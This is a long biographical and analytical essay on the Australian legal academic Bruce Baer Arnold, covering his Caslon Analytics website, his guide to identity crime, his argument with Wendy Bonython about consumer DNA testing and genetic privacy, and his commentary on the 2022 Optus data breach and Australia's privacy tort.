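# Bruce Baer Arnold: his career and his writing on privacy, genetic data and AI personhood

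## His career and the Caslon Analytics website

Bruce Baer Arnold is an Australian legal academic and Associate Professor of Law at the University of Canberra. He writes on privacy, health data, identity and the regulation of new technologies. Before joining the university, he worked in the Australian public service and then as an internet consultant. While consulting, he also wrote Caslon Analytics, a free reference website of several hundred pages on internet law and policy. His later research includes work on genetic data and on whether a machine could count as a person in law. He also writes for general readers in The Conversation, an online outlet where academics comment on the news.

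### Public service and consulting

Most of what is on record about Arnold's early career comes from Arnold himself. *Arnold biography*, a page of the Caslon site dated December 2009, lists his posts roughly in order but without years. He held corporate planning, industry development and marketing positions in the federal public service, and served as Deputy Chief Executive of the Australia Foundation for Culture and the Humanities. He then provided the secretariat for the New Technologies Working Party, a joint federal, state and territory body that looked into the internet's effects on the cultural sector and the information economy. Its work included forums on Indigenous intellectual property, digitisation and statutory deposit (publishers' duty to lodge copies of their works with libraries). He was also the internet specialist on an Intellectual Property Task Force in the federal communications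 department.

So Arnold first dealt with copyright, freedom of information and content regulation as an administrator. Caslon Analytics' *Bruce Arnold biography* (2002) introduces him as an expert in "new media" and regulation and mentions no law degree. It also announces a forthcoming book, *Mediascapes: Old Media in the Digital Environment*, and a comparative study of national information policy, but the 2009 version mentions neither.

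Caslon Analytics Pty Ltd, the small company behind the website, advertised itself as an internet research, analysis and strategy consultancy. In May 2002 it named five people: Arnold, three colleagues who worked on networks, metrics and web copy, and an associate, Mark Berthold, who had helped to develop Hong Kong's privacy law (Caslon Analytics, 2002). Its listed projects included a report on privacy developments affecting online services and a marketing strategy for an internet provider on the east coast. By 2009 Arnold's clients included the computer services company EDS, the federal departments of foreign affairs, transport and health, and the Australian Greenhouse Office. He had also appeared as an expert witness in corporate litigation.

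He sat on many advisory bodies in these years. He served on Internet Industry Association task forces on the digital divide, internet telephony and digital music, and on three panels of auDA, which administers Australia's internet domain names. He also belonged to the Canberra-region committee of AusBiotech, the biotechnology industry's association, the only one of these roles related to his later work on health and genetics.

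### The reference website

The site began as a way to serve clients and show the firm's expertise. An early list, *Caslon's guides*, has 24 entries, among them copyright, taxation, electronic money, censorship, website design and privacy. The site later added pages on print, including *typography* and others on newspapers, libraries and paper. Although the firm had other staff, Arnold's 2009 biography describes him as the site's author, and its pages carry his copyright.

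In Caslon Analytics' *background*, he says that he preferred free websites to subscription ones and recent books to articles in journals that only libraries held, and that he cited only sources in English. The guides pointed to other people's documents and commented on them, and he did not claim that they were definitive. Caslon Analytics' *the guides* adds that the commentary was meant to let readers judge both the documents and the guides themselves.

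A Caslon Analytics guide opened with an overview page, which listed the other pages with a line or two on each. Links at the foot led from one page to the next, and a side column pointed to related guides and to "profiles", which covered a single subject in more depth. The Privacy guide, for instance, had one page on Australian legislation, while a separate profile, *Australian Privacy Regimes*, detailed the federal and state statutes and the industry codes.

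The site's tone is dry and hard on enthusiasts. Caslon Analytics told prospective clients that "Few statistics are reliable. Most forecasts are absurd," and that many of their rivals would end up as "squashed cats on the information highway". The Privacy guide has a similar tone. In Caslon Analytics' *issues and conundrums*, dated October 2008, Arnold reports that more than 80% of the top 200 Australian sites asked for personal information, while fewer than 10% had a privacy policy that met the national Privacy Commissioner's principles. He gives no source for either figure. He adds that one government agency proclaimed its site free of cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, after the site had already offered him three.

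The Caslon Analytics Privacy guide also sorts scholarly writing on privacy into three groups. Some scholars, influential in Europe, treat privacy as an expression of personhood, meaning an individual's right to define who he or she is and to be left alone. Others, such as the American Alan Westin, treat it as control over what other people learn about oneself. The rest offer no grand theory and divide privacy into a few components such as secrecy, anonymity and solitude. Arnold does not choose among them in the guide. In 2008 he wrote only that privacy is "culturally conditioned" and not an absolute.

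The revision dates at the foot of the pages suggest that updates tapered off at the end of the 2000s. The main guide pages on privacy and identity crime are dated between 2003 and 2008, and the biography is dated December 2009. The copyright notice on some pages runs to 2026, but such notices can update automatically. The site is now best read as a record of law and opinion in the 2000s.

It is harder to establish who relied on the website. In the 2009 biography, Arnold says several hundred books, reports and articles by governments, academics and industry had cited his writing. He also lists the newspapers and magazines that had featured him, from the *Sydney Morning Herald* to *Der Spiegel*. He names none of the citing works, and the total covers all his writing, not just the website.

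### The guide to identity crime

One of the longest guides covered identity crime, which uses another person's identifying details, or invented ones, to deceive. It grew out of an earlier profile on identity theft, which included the page *costs* and had eight pages behind its overview. By June 2008 Caslon Analytics' overview of the guide listed 31 pages. They include pages on stolen credit cards, phishing, inflated CVs, false claims to military honours, faked deaths, people who impersonate the police, and impostors in fiction. One entry, "character", has a dash after it and no description, so the guide was evidently still growing.

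Arnold cast the subject this widely because the harms vary so much and are only partly financial. His list of impacts includes parents who discover that someone has taken over their dead child's identity, people who lose credit ratings or jobs, and a teenager with a doctored card at a nightclub door. In June 2008 the Australian Bureau of Statistics reported 499,500 victims of identity fraud, of whom 383,300, a little over three quarters, had suffered credit or bank card fraud. The Bureau put the personal cost over the preceding year at about A$976 million.

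In the best part of the guide, Caslon Analytics' *identity crime statistics* (October 2007), Arnold sets conflicting estimates side by side. A client had told him that one could go "statistics shopping" for a figure to suit any argument, and the Australian estimates support this. A study for AUSTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency, estimated that identity fraud cost the community A$1.1 billion in 2001–02, more than half of it spent on responding to the problem. The Australian Bankers' Association estimated the banks' own losses at A$25 million a year.

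In February 2006 the Home Office announced that identity fraud cost Britain £1.7 billion a year. Apacs, which represented banks and other payment companies, immediately disputed the £504 million that the Home Office had attributed to it as an estimate of identity fraud on plastic cards. Apacs said this was the total for all card fraud, and that identity fraud made up less than £37 million of it. A further £395 million was the annual cost of money laundering. The Home Office admitted it had included this sum for illustration and had no figures on how much laundering depended on false identities. If the total included both sums, accepting both objections would cut it by about half.

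For the United States, Arnold starts with a Federal Trade Commission survey of 4,000 people, which put the cost in 2002 at US$48 billion for business and US$5 billion for consumers. He counters it with a remark by Fred Cate, an American law professor, that losses of US$48 billion would mean a banking crisis, since they would consume roughly half of what US banks earned in 2005. He also contrasts the 3.6 million victims that the Justice Department found in 2004 with the Commission's 9.3 million. Those figures are less comparable than he suggests, and some of the gap arises because the Justice Department counted households over six months while the Commission counted people over a year.

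Arnold attributes the confusion to differing definitions of the offence, underreporting, and disagreement among analysts about how often a data leak leads to a theft and who bears the cost. His explanation is persuasive, but he offers no estimate of his own and does not rank the ones he has collected. The guide's overview still gives the Commission's combined figure of US$53 billion, qualified only by the verb "claimed".

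In *Australian identity law*, a Caslon Analytics page from June 2005, Arnold divides the relevant statutes into those that prohibit acts such as forgery and impersonation, those that help victims repair the damage, and those that oblige organisations to protect the information they hold. He then lists offences by jurisdiction, including impersonation provisions in a New South Wales law on tow trucks and a Tasmanian law on fertilisers. South Australia had gone furthest, with a 2004 Act that makes it an offence to assume a false identity in order to commit a serious crime, even if the crime does not take place or the owner of the identity agreed. Arnold thought a single national statute on identity crime unlikely.

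Arnold also presented this material to practitioners. In May 2007 he gave a paper titled *Identity Crime* to an insurance industry discussion group, and in October he gave a second paper with the same title to a course on serious crime at the Australian Federal Police College. He told the police that effective responses had to be "agnostic" and neutral between technologies, and that most statistics on identity crime carried major uncertainties.

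### The Privacy Act and its regulator

Australian organisations' duty to protect personal information rests largely on the Privacy Act 1988, the main national law on handling such information. Caslon Analytics' *the 1988 Commonwealth Act* recounts that Parliament passed it to govern the federal bureaucracy, a decade after the first proposals. Amendments in 2000 extended it to much of the private sector. Its core is now 13 Australian Privacy Principles, which govern the collection, use, storage and disclosure of personal information, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Overview of Australian privacy law* explains. The Act applies to federal agencies and, with many exceptions, to private organisations that turn over more than about A$3 million a year, a threshold that DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Australia* also gives. It does not cover state and territory agencies, including public hospitals, as the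 free legal information service AustLII notes.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Act. According to DLA Piper, the Commissioner can open investigations without a complaint and can seek civil penalties. An organisation that suffers a data breach likely to cause serious harm has 30 days to assess it, and must report to the OAIC and warn the people at risk.

Before the private-sector rules took effect in December 2001, Arnold predicted in Caslon Analytics' *Australian legislation* that Parliament would strengthen the Act to match overseas standards. He gave no date, so the prediction was fairly safe. Parliament amended the Act again in late 2024 and, among other changes, created a privacy tort, which is a right to sue someone for a serious invasion of privacy.

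### The University of Canberra

By December 2009 Arnold was teaching law at the University of Canberra and working on a PhD there. He already had the university's Juris Doctor, a law degree at master's level, as well as a Dean's award for excellence and a Thomson Reuters prize. The university confirms that he later completed the doctorate, which dealt with the construction of legal identity and followed naturally from the Caslon guide.

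The order of Arnold's academic ranks is clearer than their dates. An undated author note to his article on health lobbyists lists him as Assistant Professor and director of the Juris Doctor program, a degree he had taken himself. His blog, *barnold law*, which has posts up to February 2026, and his university profile, which has entries up to May 2026, both give his present rank as Associate Professor. Many of the blog's recent posts introduce a new report, article or judgment and quote from it, much as the Caslon guides did.

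He teaches equity and trusts, and intellectual property, to undergraduates and postgraduates. According to the university, he also has expertise in contract, legal theory, privacy and cybersecurity, and has won teaching awards, which it does not name. He researches neurotechnology and "neurorights" (legal protections for the brain and mental life), identity vetting and identity crime, privacy and freedom of information, and reparations by corporations. He also studies political philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes, John Rawls and Judith Shklar.

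Outside the university, his roles have mostly concerned privacy and health data. LexisNexis' undated author page, *Bruce Baer Arnold*, lists him on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, a civil society group, and on working parties on health data at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in 2014. The Conversation also lists him on the editorial board of *Privacy Law Bulletin*. According to the university's profile, he has been vice-chair of "a leading civil society body", which the profile does not name but which may well be the Foundation.

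Claims about his influence come from the same kind of page. The university says that a wide range of parliamentary committee and law reform commission reports have cited his research, and LexisNexis says that such reports have quoted his submissions "extensively". Neither identifies a report. The university lists two recent submissions to inquiries. He wrote one with two others in August 2023, on a bill about electoral and road safety law. The other, from September 2025, is on a report by the Inspector of the Australian Capital Territory's Integrity Commission. These submissions are evidence that he takes part in such inquiries, but not that the resulting reports rely on his work.

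Arnold's largest recent publication is the *Research Handbook on Corporate Psychopaths*, which he edited with B. Sheehy and C. R. Boddy and which Edward Elgar published in April 2026. It is about people with psychopathic traits who work, and often rise, in organisations, a departure from his writing on privacy. Arnold alone wrote the chapters on military leadership and religious leadership, and he co-wrote the introduction and the chapters on the law and on the health and aged care sectors. From June 2020 to November 2021, he was a co-investigator on a project led by Sheehy on the regulation of social media and fake news.

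Arnold's monograph on identity crime was due in 2023, but there is no clear sign that it was published. His university profile does not list it, though the profile shows only his five newest publications, all from the handbook. He has written one peer-reviewed chapter on the subject. In *True Crime Through A Feminist Identity Lens*, he discusses women, identity crime and the true crime genre.

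## His argument about consumer DNA testing

Arnold wrote his main publications on genetic data with Wendy Bonython, who teaches torts and medical law at Bond University and has a doctorate in molecular medicine. The subject is closely related to his earlier work on identity crime. Unlike a stolen card number or a name, a person's genetic data can't be changed, and it also reveals something about their relatives. In January 2014, Arnold and Bonython (2014) warned on Croakey, an Australian health news site, that combining bulk health records with genetic data would create a commercially valuable database, "ripe for exploitation" by drug companies and insurers. Their fullest treatment of consumer DNA testing (genetic tests sold to the public without a doctor or hospital) is *The Indignity of Abstraction* (Arnold and Bonython, 2019), which argues that the business is an affront to dignity.

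### From the swab to the database

The best-known sellers are American firms such as 23andMe and Ancestry, which market their tests worldwide over the internet. Some firms promise to find a customer's ancestors, others advise on athletic or academic talent, and a few in effect sell paternity tests. Arnold and Bonython call the business "recreational genomics", partly because the firms sell their reports as entertainment and so avoid the liability that an Australian clinician would have for medical advice.

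The customer pays a small fee and sends in a cheek swab, which the firm analyses to produce a report. On Arnold and Bonython's account, the firm then adds the data to its database and discards the sample, so the rules on biobanks (stores of blood, organs and other human material) do not apply. The firm can search the data for years to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the customer signed up. It can also sell the database or license parts of it to drug companies and insurers. Arnold and Bonython recount in *Not as Good as Gold* that in 2018 the drug company GSK invested in 23andMe and signed an exclusive agreement that drew on data from five million people. They doubt that many well-informed people would give such data directly to a drug company.

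23andMe, the best-known firm, stores its customers' saliva samples as well as their data, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). The point about biobanks therefore does not apply to 23andMe, only to firms that throw the sample away.

### A sister's sample and her brother's objection

Suppose a woman sends a swab to a testing firm, though her brother objects. Full siblings share about half their DNA on average, so the firm can infer things about him from her data, some much more confidently than others. Both have their mother's mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes, so the firm in effect learns his maternal line. If she inherited the variant that causes Huntington's disease from one parent, he has a one in two chance of having it too. If she has two copies of a recessive variant, from parents who carry one copy each, he has a one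 in four chance of two copies and a one in two chance of one. If she has neither variant, the firm learns much less about him.

The testing firm may not know that a customer's relative exists unless she enters him in a family tree. But anyone who can connect the two can draw inferences about him from her DNA, and can also start with an unknown person's DNA and find a relative in the database. In 2018 investigators in California identified a suspected serial killer this way, by searching data that hobbyists had shared on a genealogy site.

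The brother can do very little legally. The contract is between his sister and the firm, and under the doctrine of privity an outsider generally cannot enforce or alter a contract. Arnold and Bonython point out that he has no standing to stop her, no guaranteed access to the data and no share in any licence fee. Property law is little help, because few rules settle who owns genetic data. The privacy tort of 2024 came after their article, but it may not help him either, because a probability calculated from his sister's saliva seems a weak basis for a claim.

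Privacy statutes have a similar difficulty because they centre on individual autonomy, according to Australian Genomics' *Summary Health Legal Report* (2018), and here two people's autonomy conflicts. Australian law recognises relatives' interest in each other's genes, but mainly their interest in learning about them. In 2006 Parliament amended the Privacy Act to permit disclosure of a person's genetic information to blood relatives without consent, if this would avoid or lessen serious illness. The brother may therefore sometimes learn what his sister would rather keep private. But he cannot stop her from disclosing the genetic information they share, so his only real option is to persuade her not to.

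### The appeal to Kant

Arnold and Bonython base their moral argument on Kant, who held that people have a dignity that forbids treating them merely as a means to an end. They think the testing business does this by "abstracting" people, or treating them as sets of genetic data to be mined. Customers may not understand what they have agreed to, and nobody has asked their relatives for consent. Arnold and Bonython also object that investors keep the proceeds, and they compare the case of Henrietta Lacks, an American whose cancer cells became a commercial product worldwide. The problems of consent and proceeds need separate remedies, because paying relatives would not make up for failing to ask them.

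Bonython and Arnold's *Privacy, Personhood, and Property in the Age of Genomics* (2015) argues that the law has a gap, because traditional ideas of the person fit poorly with rights over data that has left the body. They wanted more countries to help develop a coherent framework, instead of relying on a small number of stakeholders. In *Not as Good as Gold*, a chapter in the collection *Good Data*, they argue that good genetic data must respect the people it came from, whereas researchers and investors tend to ask only that it be accurate and plentiful. Their most extreme example is the data that Nazi doctors collected by experimenting on prisoners, which would be tainted however accurate it was. They also favour treating the human genome as a commons, rather than letting companies such as Myriad Genetics assert patents over genes.

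The argument depends heavily on the word "merely". A patient and a doctor use each other as means, but neither wrongs the other, because both have agreed. A customer who understands and accepts the licensing is in much the same position, so the objection is strongest where consent is poorly informed. The brother's case is harder. He has agreed to nothing, but it is not obvious that the firm is using him at all. If his sister told a friend that their father had Huntington's disease, she would reveal the same one-in-two risk, and few people would say she had treated her brother as a means. Unlike the sister, the firm keeps the information indefinitely and makes money from it. Even so, the brother's complaint is strongest when somebody acts on an inference about him, for instance by refusing him insurance. The argument therefore seems stronger as a case for limiting such uses than as a case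 against collecting the data.

Arnold and Bonython consider the objection that nobody is harmed when police catch a murderer or a customer forgoes a royalty. They answer that procedure matters in itself, that warrants exist to protect citizens from abuse, and that convenience does not make a search legitimate. They also concede that shoppers give supermarkets data through loyalty schemes with no direct reward, but say those schemes raise similar questions about informed choice.

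*Can you Insure the DNA Dozen?* (2010), a post on BMJ's *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, is more dismissive. It suggests that arguments for genetic privacy are "often bunk" because human genomes are overwhelmingly the same. They are, but this is a weak argument against genetic privacy, because drug companies and insurers are interested in the small part that varies, and that part runs in families.

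Medical benefit does not answer the Kantian objection either, since on Kant's view a gain to other people cannot replace consent. Arnold and Bonython accept that large genetic databases could improve diagnosis and treatment, and they do not want to ban consumer DNA testing. Elphinstone (2024), in *Risk of 'genetic discrimination' by insurance companies is ruining people's trust*, reports a representative survey of 1,000 Australians about donating to a national biobank. Only 14% would not donate under any circumstances, while 63% were open to donating but wary of commercial involvement. On those figures, researchers could ask for consent and still get a great deal of data, if people trusted whoever held it.

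### Australian regulators and the proposed framework

Arnold and Bonython think regulators have been slow to act. The tests fit awkwardly into the usual categories of medicines and medical devices, many sellers are overseas, and the agencies are short of money. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to 23andMe telling it to desist. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration had powers of its own but held back, while the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, was more active on health products generally. Some results were apparently bogus. Arnold and Bonython cite a Canadian news report about dog samples that came back as evidence of First Nations ancestry. Nicol, Hagger and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Australian firms that sold these tests in 2012–13 and found that many did not comply with the rules.

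Arnold and Bonython regard closing or nationalising 23andMe as politically impractical, but add that "we do not need to feed them". Their proposed framework starts with public education, which might prompt families to discuss testing before one member signs up. Firms would have to tell customers that the report is not a medical service and that they should consult a clinician. Police would not be allowed to use private DNA databases as a substitute for official forensic ones, which have rules on access. Privacy law would deal more firmly with data breaches, informed consent and misuse by third parties. People could give samples to a not-for-profit repository with independent supervision and a strict ethical code instead of to a commercial firm. Australia would also press for an international agreement with "more bite" than UNESCO's declarations.

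Most of this would protect the customer. The brother would benefit mainly from the limits on police and other third parties, and from any conversation his sister was willing to have.

### Whether one relative's consent could depend on another's

The authors do not propose giving a brother a veto over his sister's test, though that would be the obvious way to protect him. A veto would let him prevent her from learning about her own body, which would plainly interfere with her autonomy. It would also be hard to limit to brothers, because parents, children and cousins have a similar claim. If a woman needed six relatives to agree, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about 26% of the time. Merely asking them would tell the whole family that she was considering a test.

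A more workable rule would separate the test from later uses of the data. The sister could decide alone whether to get a report, but her consent would not allow anyone to use the results against her brother. This approach has some support in American scholarship. Simana, in *Genetic Property Governance*, criticises US law for recognising only one owner of an individual's genome at a time, when several parties may have legitimate interests in it. Relatives could have such an interest without each holding a veto.

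### Life insurance since October 2026

Australia now has a rule of roughly this sort for life insurance. In 2019 Arnold and Bonython named insurers among possible buyers of genetic databases and said the law on disclosing test results to them needed clarifying. The same year the Financial Services Council, an industry body, introduced a voluntary moratorium on the use of results. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), insurers could still ask for results when someone wanted more than A$500,000 of cover for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness, or A$4,000 a month for lost income. In June 2023 a Monash University report found the moratorium inadequate.

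From 8 October 2026, the Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) made it an offence for a life insurer to decide on cover using a risk assessment for which anyone solicited or used "protected genetic information". The term covers test results and the fact that a person has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to, as well as the same facts about blood relatives. The Act defines genetic testing to include any analysis of information from a person's DNA, so a consumer report appears to count.

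The law therefore protects the brother whatever his sister has signed. An insurer that licensed a consumer database and used her results to price his policy would break the law. The insurer could use genetic information only if he, his agent or his authorised doctor had volunteered it, he or his agent had consented in writing, and the use did not disadvantage him.

Despite the ban, insurers may consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a relative, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test. So an insurer may ask the brother whether his sister has breast cancer, but not whether she has had a test for breast cancer risk. The Act also does not change the rules for drug companies, employers or the police.

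The government wanted the ban to stop fear of insurers from deterring people from tests that could save their lives, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026). This official rationale has little to do with dignity. Industry bodies had argued that a total ban would raise premiums, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blogger thought that withholding a known risk from an insurer "looks like cheating". The cost is real, because people who know they are at high risk have more reason to buy cover. Parliament has required reviews of the law every five years, which should give some idea of how large that cost is.

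### What happened to 23andMe's data

Arnold and Bonython also warned that many of the smaller testing firms would "exist only fleetingly" and leave it unclear who should look after their data. They contrasted those firms with well-known global businesses such as 23andMe, but 23andMe itself filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A breach in 2023 had exposed the data of almost 7 million of its customers, according to Phillips and Charbonneau.

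The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of US$256 million. More than two dozen US states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic information should not be sold like ordinary property. The court reopened the bidding, and TTAM Research Institute won with US$305 million, according to Fortune's *Anne Wojcicki nonprofit acquires 23andMe* (2025). TTAM was a nonprofit that Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up that May. It completed the purchase on 14 July, according to 23andMe's *TTAM Research Institute, A Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation, Completes The Acquisition* (2025). Three days later it filed to change its name to 23andMe Research Institute, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office noted in *Attorney General Ellison issues updated consumer alert about 23andMe bankruptcy* (2025).

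The warning was partly right. The data did get a custodian, but only because somebody bought it, and the buyer could easily have been a drug company. Customers had more control than the 2019 article suggested. Arnold and Bonython had written that these firms' terms do not let contributors revoke consent, yet by mid-June 2025 about 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data, roughly one in eight of the more than 15 million customers that Michigan Public (2025) reports. However, deletion cannot recall data that a firm has already passed on, and it was open only to customers, so the brother could not have removed his sister's record.

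The institute that now owns 23andMe is a little like the not-for-profit repository that Arnold and Bonython had proposed, and it promised to improve the company's privacy policies. But they had also wanted independent supervision, and the institute's leader built the original commercial database.

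## The Optus data breach and his press commentary on privacy

Optus is one of Australia's largest telephone and internet companies. Its customers had less choice about handing over their data than 23andMe's did, because the law requires people to identify themselves to get a mobile phone. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* reports that in September 2022 an intruder accessed the personal information of about 9.5 million current, former and prospective Optus customers, and that some of it later appeared on the dark web. The data included dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses, driver's licences and passport numbers, according to Capital Brief's *Deloitte's Optus cyber incident report will be part of class action case* (2023). Early counts were nearly 10 million people, and even the lower figure is more than a third of Australia's population.

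### "Into the breach"

Arnold's essay on the breach, "Into the breach", appeared in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. He writes that little was known about the breach as of "early September 2022", but the date must be a slip, since Optus disclosed the breach on 22 September.

The essay is more about trust than computer security. Arnold starts with a 2019 election study from the Australian National University, in which only 25% of Australians thought people in government could be trusted and 56% thought government was run for "a few big interests". He thinks data breaches deepen this distrust. People have to give up personal data to vote, rent a house or open a bank account, and they reasonably expect whoever receives it to look after it. He would like organisations to see themselves as custodians of data rather than its owners.

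Arnold thought the breach mattered more for the kind of data involved than for the number of people affected or the method of attack. Criminals can combine official identifiers with other stolen data to commit various identity crimes, the subject of his old Caslon guide. Some of the identifiers seemed to have been collected years before, when customers opened their accounts. He did not think the breach was exceptional, and he thought it highly likely that Optus's competitors and many public bodies had similar "troves" that they should have deleted.

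Arnold argues that for thirty years Australia has preferred "light touch" regulation on the unspoken assumption that customers will punish a careless company by leaving. He expected many Optus customers to stay. Some would conclude that its rival Telstra was just as vulnerable, and he thought they would be right because Telstra had suffered repeated breaches without significant penalties. Others would develop "data breach fatigue", decide that breaches were inevitable and become less careful themselves.

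He gives no figures on how many customers leave after a breach, but his reasoning is sound. Leaving doesn't retrieve the data, and the Optus breach exposed former customers too. Optus itself stated the assumption, at least in part, in its submission to the government's review of the Privacy Act. Salinger Privacy, a consultancy, quotes the company as saying that businesses that breach the Act "will lose business and customers".

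### Apologies, credit monitoring and consultants

Optus apologised in a media release, messages to customers and full-page newspaper advertisements. Arnold calls the apology formulaic. He accepts that such wording may be heartfelt, but expects customers to doubt it when executives keep their jobs and bonuses. He adds that companies often justify those bonuses by pointing to the work of repairing the brand.

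Optus also offered affected customers a period of credit monitoring by Equifax, a large credit reporting company. This may help with financial fraud but does little for most health data. Equifax was an awkward choice because it had a larger breach of its own in 2017, which appears to have exposed the details of about 147.9 million Americans and 15.2 million Britons. Arnold presumes that many customers will keep the service when Optus stops paying for it, which would mean Equifax gained business from the Optus breach.

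Arnold complained that consultants' reviews are often neither hard-hitting nor fully informed, and rarely tell the public much. He conceded that secrecy can keep useful details from hackers, but hoped Optus would share what it learned with government agencies and competitors.

Later events support his doubts about openness. Optus had commissioned a report from the consultancy Deloitte, and when customers sued, it tried to withhold the report as legally privileged, arguing that its main purpose was legal advice. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court rejected this argument in 2023. Three judges of the Full Court also held that the report was not privileged, according to AustLII's *Litigation and Investigations*. The customers' lawyers could therefore use the report, but that did not make it public. Companies can also arrange for such reports to be privileged. In similar litigation over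 a breach at the health insurer Medibank in October 2022, the court protected narrower technical reports that Medibank's lawyers had commissioned directly.

### Weak regulators and the alternatives

Arnold blames the regulators as well as the law. He considers the statutes inconsistent and overlapping, with many covering only one kind of data or one technology. He describes the national, state and territory privacy commissioners as underfunded, short of in-house expertise and open to influence from the bodies they regulate. He says they seldom condemn bad practice promptly in public, and that they interpret the Privacy Act to require the lowest common practice rather than the best.

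He therefore doubted that a new statute would be enough. He cited as a precedent the Hayne Royal Commission, which exposed misconduct in banking and finance. It caused several months of outrage and led to promises of tougher laws, some of which the government abandoned during the pandemic.

Arnold was not reassured by the government's early response to the Optus breach, a proposal to let telecommunications companies share more customer data with banks to prevent fraud. He pointed out that this would respond to an unauthorised disclosure by allowing more disclosures, and would increase the amount of data available to hackers. The recipients would apparently have to promise to follow privacy rules, but Optus already had rules to follow. He preferred to strengthen regulators' capability as well as their formal powers.

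In October 2022 Salinger Privacy agreed with him about the banks and the OAIC's budget, but was more worried that politicians would rush into bad law, which it called "privacy theatre". It opposed several popular proposals, including a right to erasure, under which customers could ask a company to delete their data. It argued that few people would have time to use such a right, and that the Privacy Act already requires companies to delete data they no longer need.

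Salinger Privacy objected that a company can keep data collected for one purpose if it has any other lawful use for the data, such as marketing. It wanted Parliament to tie the retention period to the original purpose and make companies delete the data without being asked. It also wanted a ban on collecting or storing passport and licence numbers unless the law requires it. Arnold had called for an up-to-date framework on old identifiers, consistent with the existing rules on disposal. Salinger Privacy's proposal is more useful because it identifies the loophole in those rules.

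### The privacy tort

Arnold supports a privacy tort, which successive law reform and parliamentary reports had broadly endorsed. In *ABC v Lenah Game Meats*, the High Court did not rule out developing such a right through the courts, but signalled that Parliament might be better placed to create it. Contrary to the usual fears about the media, he thinks the tort need not end investigative journalism, make media companies unviable or do much damage to Australia's implied freedom of political communication.

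However, he thought it "very unlikely" to help people caught up in a breach like Optus's, mainly because they would struggle to prove causation. Suppose a fraudster takes out a loan in the name of a woman whose details were in the Optus data. To recover the loss from Optus, she would have to show that the fraudster got her details from this breach rather than another, which might be years old or little publicised. Optus could admit the breach, and even agree to pay for a new passport, without accepting responsibility for the loan. Arnold feared that victims who discovered this would conclude that the justice system favours large corporations.

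The tort that Parliament created in 2024 came into force on 10 June 2025. According to Astris Law, a claimant must show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless, and the court must also weigh the public interest. Leder and Ferrali write that the tort can apply to people and organisations that the Privacy Act's principles don't cover. Claimants need not prove damage, and Bennett & Philp put the maximum award at A$478,550.

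This reduces the difficulty Arnold identified. The woman in the example could in principle claim for distress at the exposure itself without tracing the loan to anybody, though she would still need to prove causation to recover the money. The fault requirement is a bigger obstacle. In a typical breach, the hacker acts intentionally, but the company has at most been careless, and carelessness is not enough. She might have a case if managers knew of a serious weakness and had no good reason for leaving it unfixed, but she would still have to persuade a court that this failure invaded her privacy. Arnold's prediction therefore looks right, though largely for a reason he did not give. The tort also came too late to apply to the 2022 breach.

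The early cases involve deliberate disclosure. Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025) recounts the first published judgment, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, in which a New South Wales court granted a temporary injunction in October 2025. The dispute concerned wedding photographs posted online and an alleged "campaign of extortion". Mooney, Austin and Ferrali describe what could be the first substantial claim, in which the restaurateur Maurice Terzini is suing his former wife and the media company Nine over private information she allegedly gave to a journalist.

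A Victorian court had meanwhile recognised a right to sue for invasion of privacy without any statute. In *Waller v Barrett* (2024), it awarded A$30,000 but left open whether the claim was a tort, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right*. Higher courts have not yet settled the point.

### The cases against Optus

The OAIC sued Optus in the Federal Court on 8 August 2025, almost three years after the breach. It alleges that from about 17 October 2019 to 20 September 2022 Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of about 9.5 million people, Pollock (2025) reports in *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*. The maximum penalty is A$2.22 million per contravention, and the OAIC alleges one contravention for each person (The New Daily, 2025). The theoretical maximum is therefore about A$21 trillion,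 roughly 200 times the market value of Optus's parent company, Singtel, which makes it a poor guide to what Optus might pay. By comparison, the first civil penalties that a court ordered under the Privacy Act, against the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs, came to A$5.8 million, the OAIC notes.

The court will not hear the OAIC's case until 2027. Nicholson (2026), in *Data Privacy And Information Security*, adds that the concise statement of the OAIC's allegations will remain private for the foreseeable future, so other companies can learn little from it. The equivalent statement in the Medibank case is public, and it names specific precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in remotely. The OAIC announced no outcome against Optus in its *Media centre* between late July and early November 2026.

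The customers' class action is on a similar timetable. Justice Beach has set aside eight weeks from 7 June 2027 for the first stage of the trial, unless an earlier date opens up in April, according to Sinha (2025), in *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*. The customers allege negligence, breach of contract, breach of confidence and breaches of several statutes. They want compensation for distress and the costs of responding to the breach, and orders that Optus delete data. These claims largely avoid the causation problem because distress and the cost of a new licence result from the breach itself, regardless of who later commits fraud.

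A separate case gives stronger support to Arnold's view of the regulator. In August 2021 the OAIC (2021) announced an investigation into the publication of Optus customers' details in the White Pages, the public phone directory, after the customers had asked to be left out. In June 2026 it found that Optus had breached the privacy of 51,000 customers, as iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy* reports. The OAIC concedes in its determination that some of the issues are "now outdated" because so much time has passed.

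The OAIC is nevertheless more forceful than the regulator Arnold described in 2022. It has taken Optus, Medibank and Australian Clinical Labs to court, and has secured an A$50 million payment program from Meta. Arnold had asked whether the Optus breach would be an "inflection point" or business as usual. In October 2026 the OAIC reported that notified breaches, including large-scale ones, were still rising. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but it gives little reason to think organisations have become much safer.

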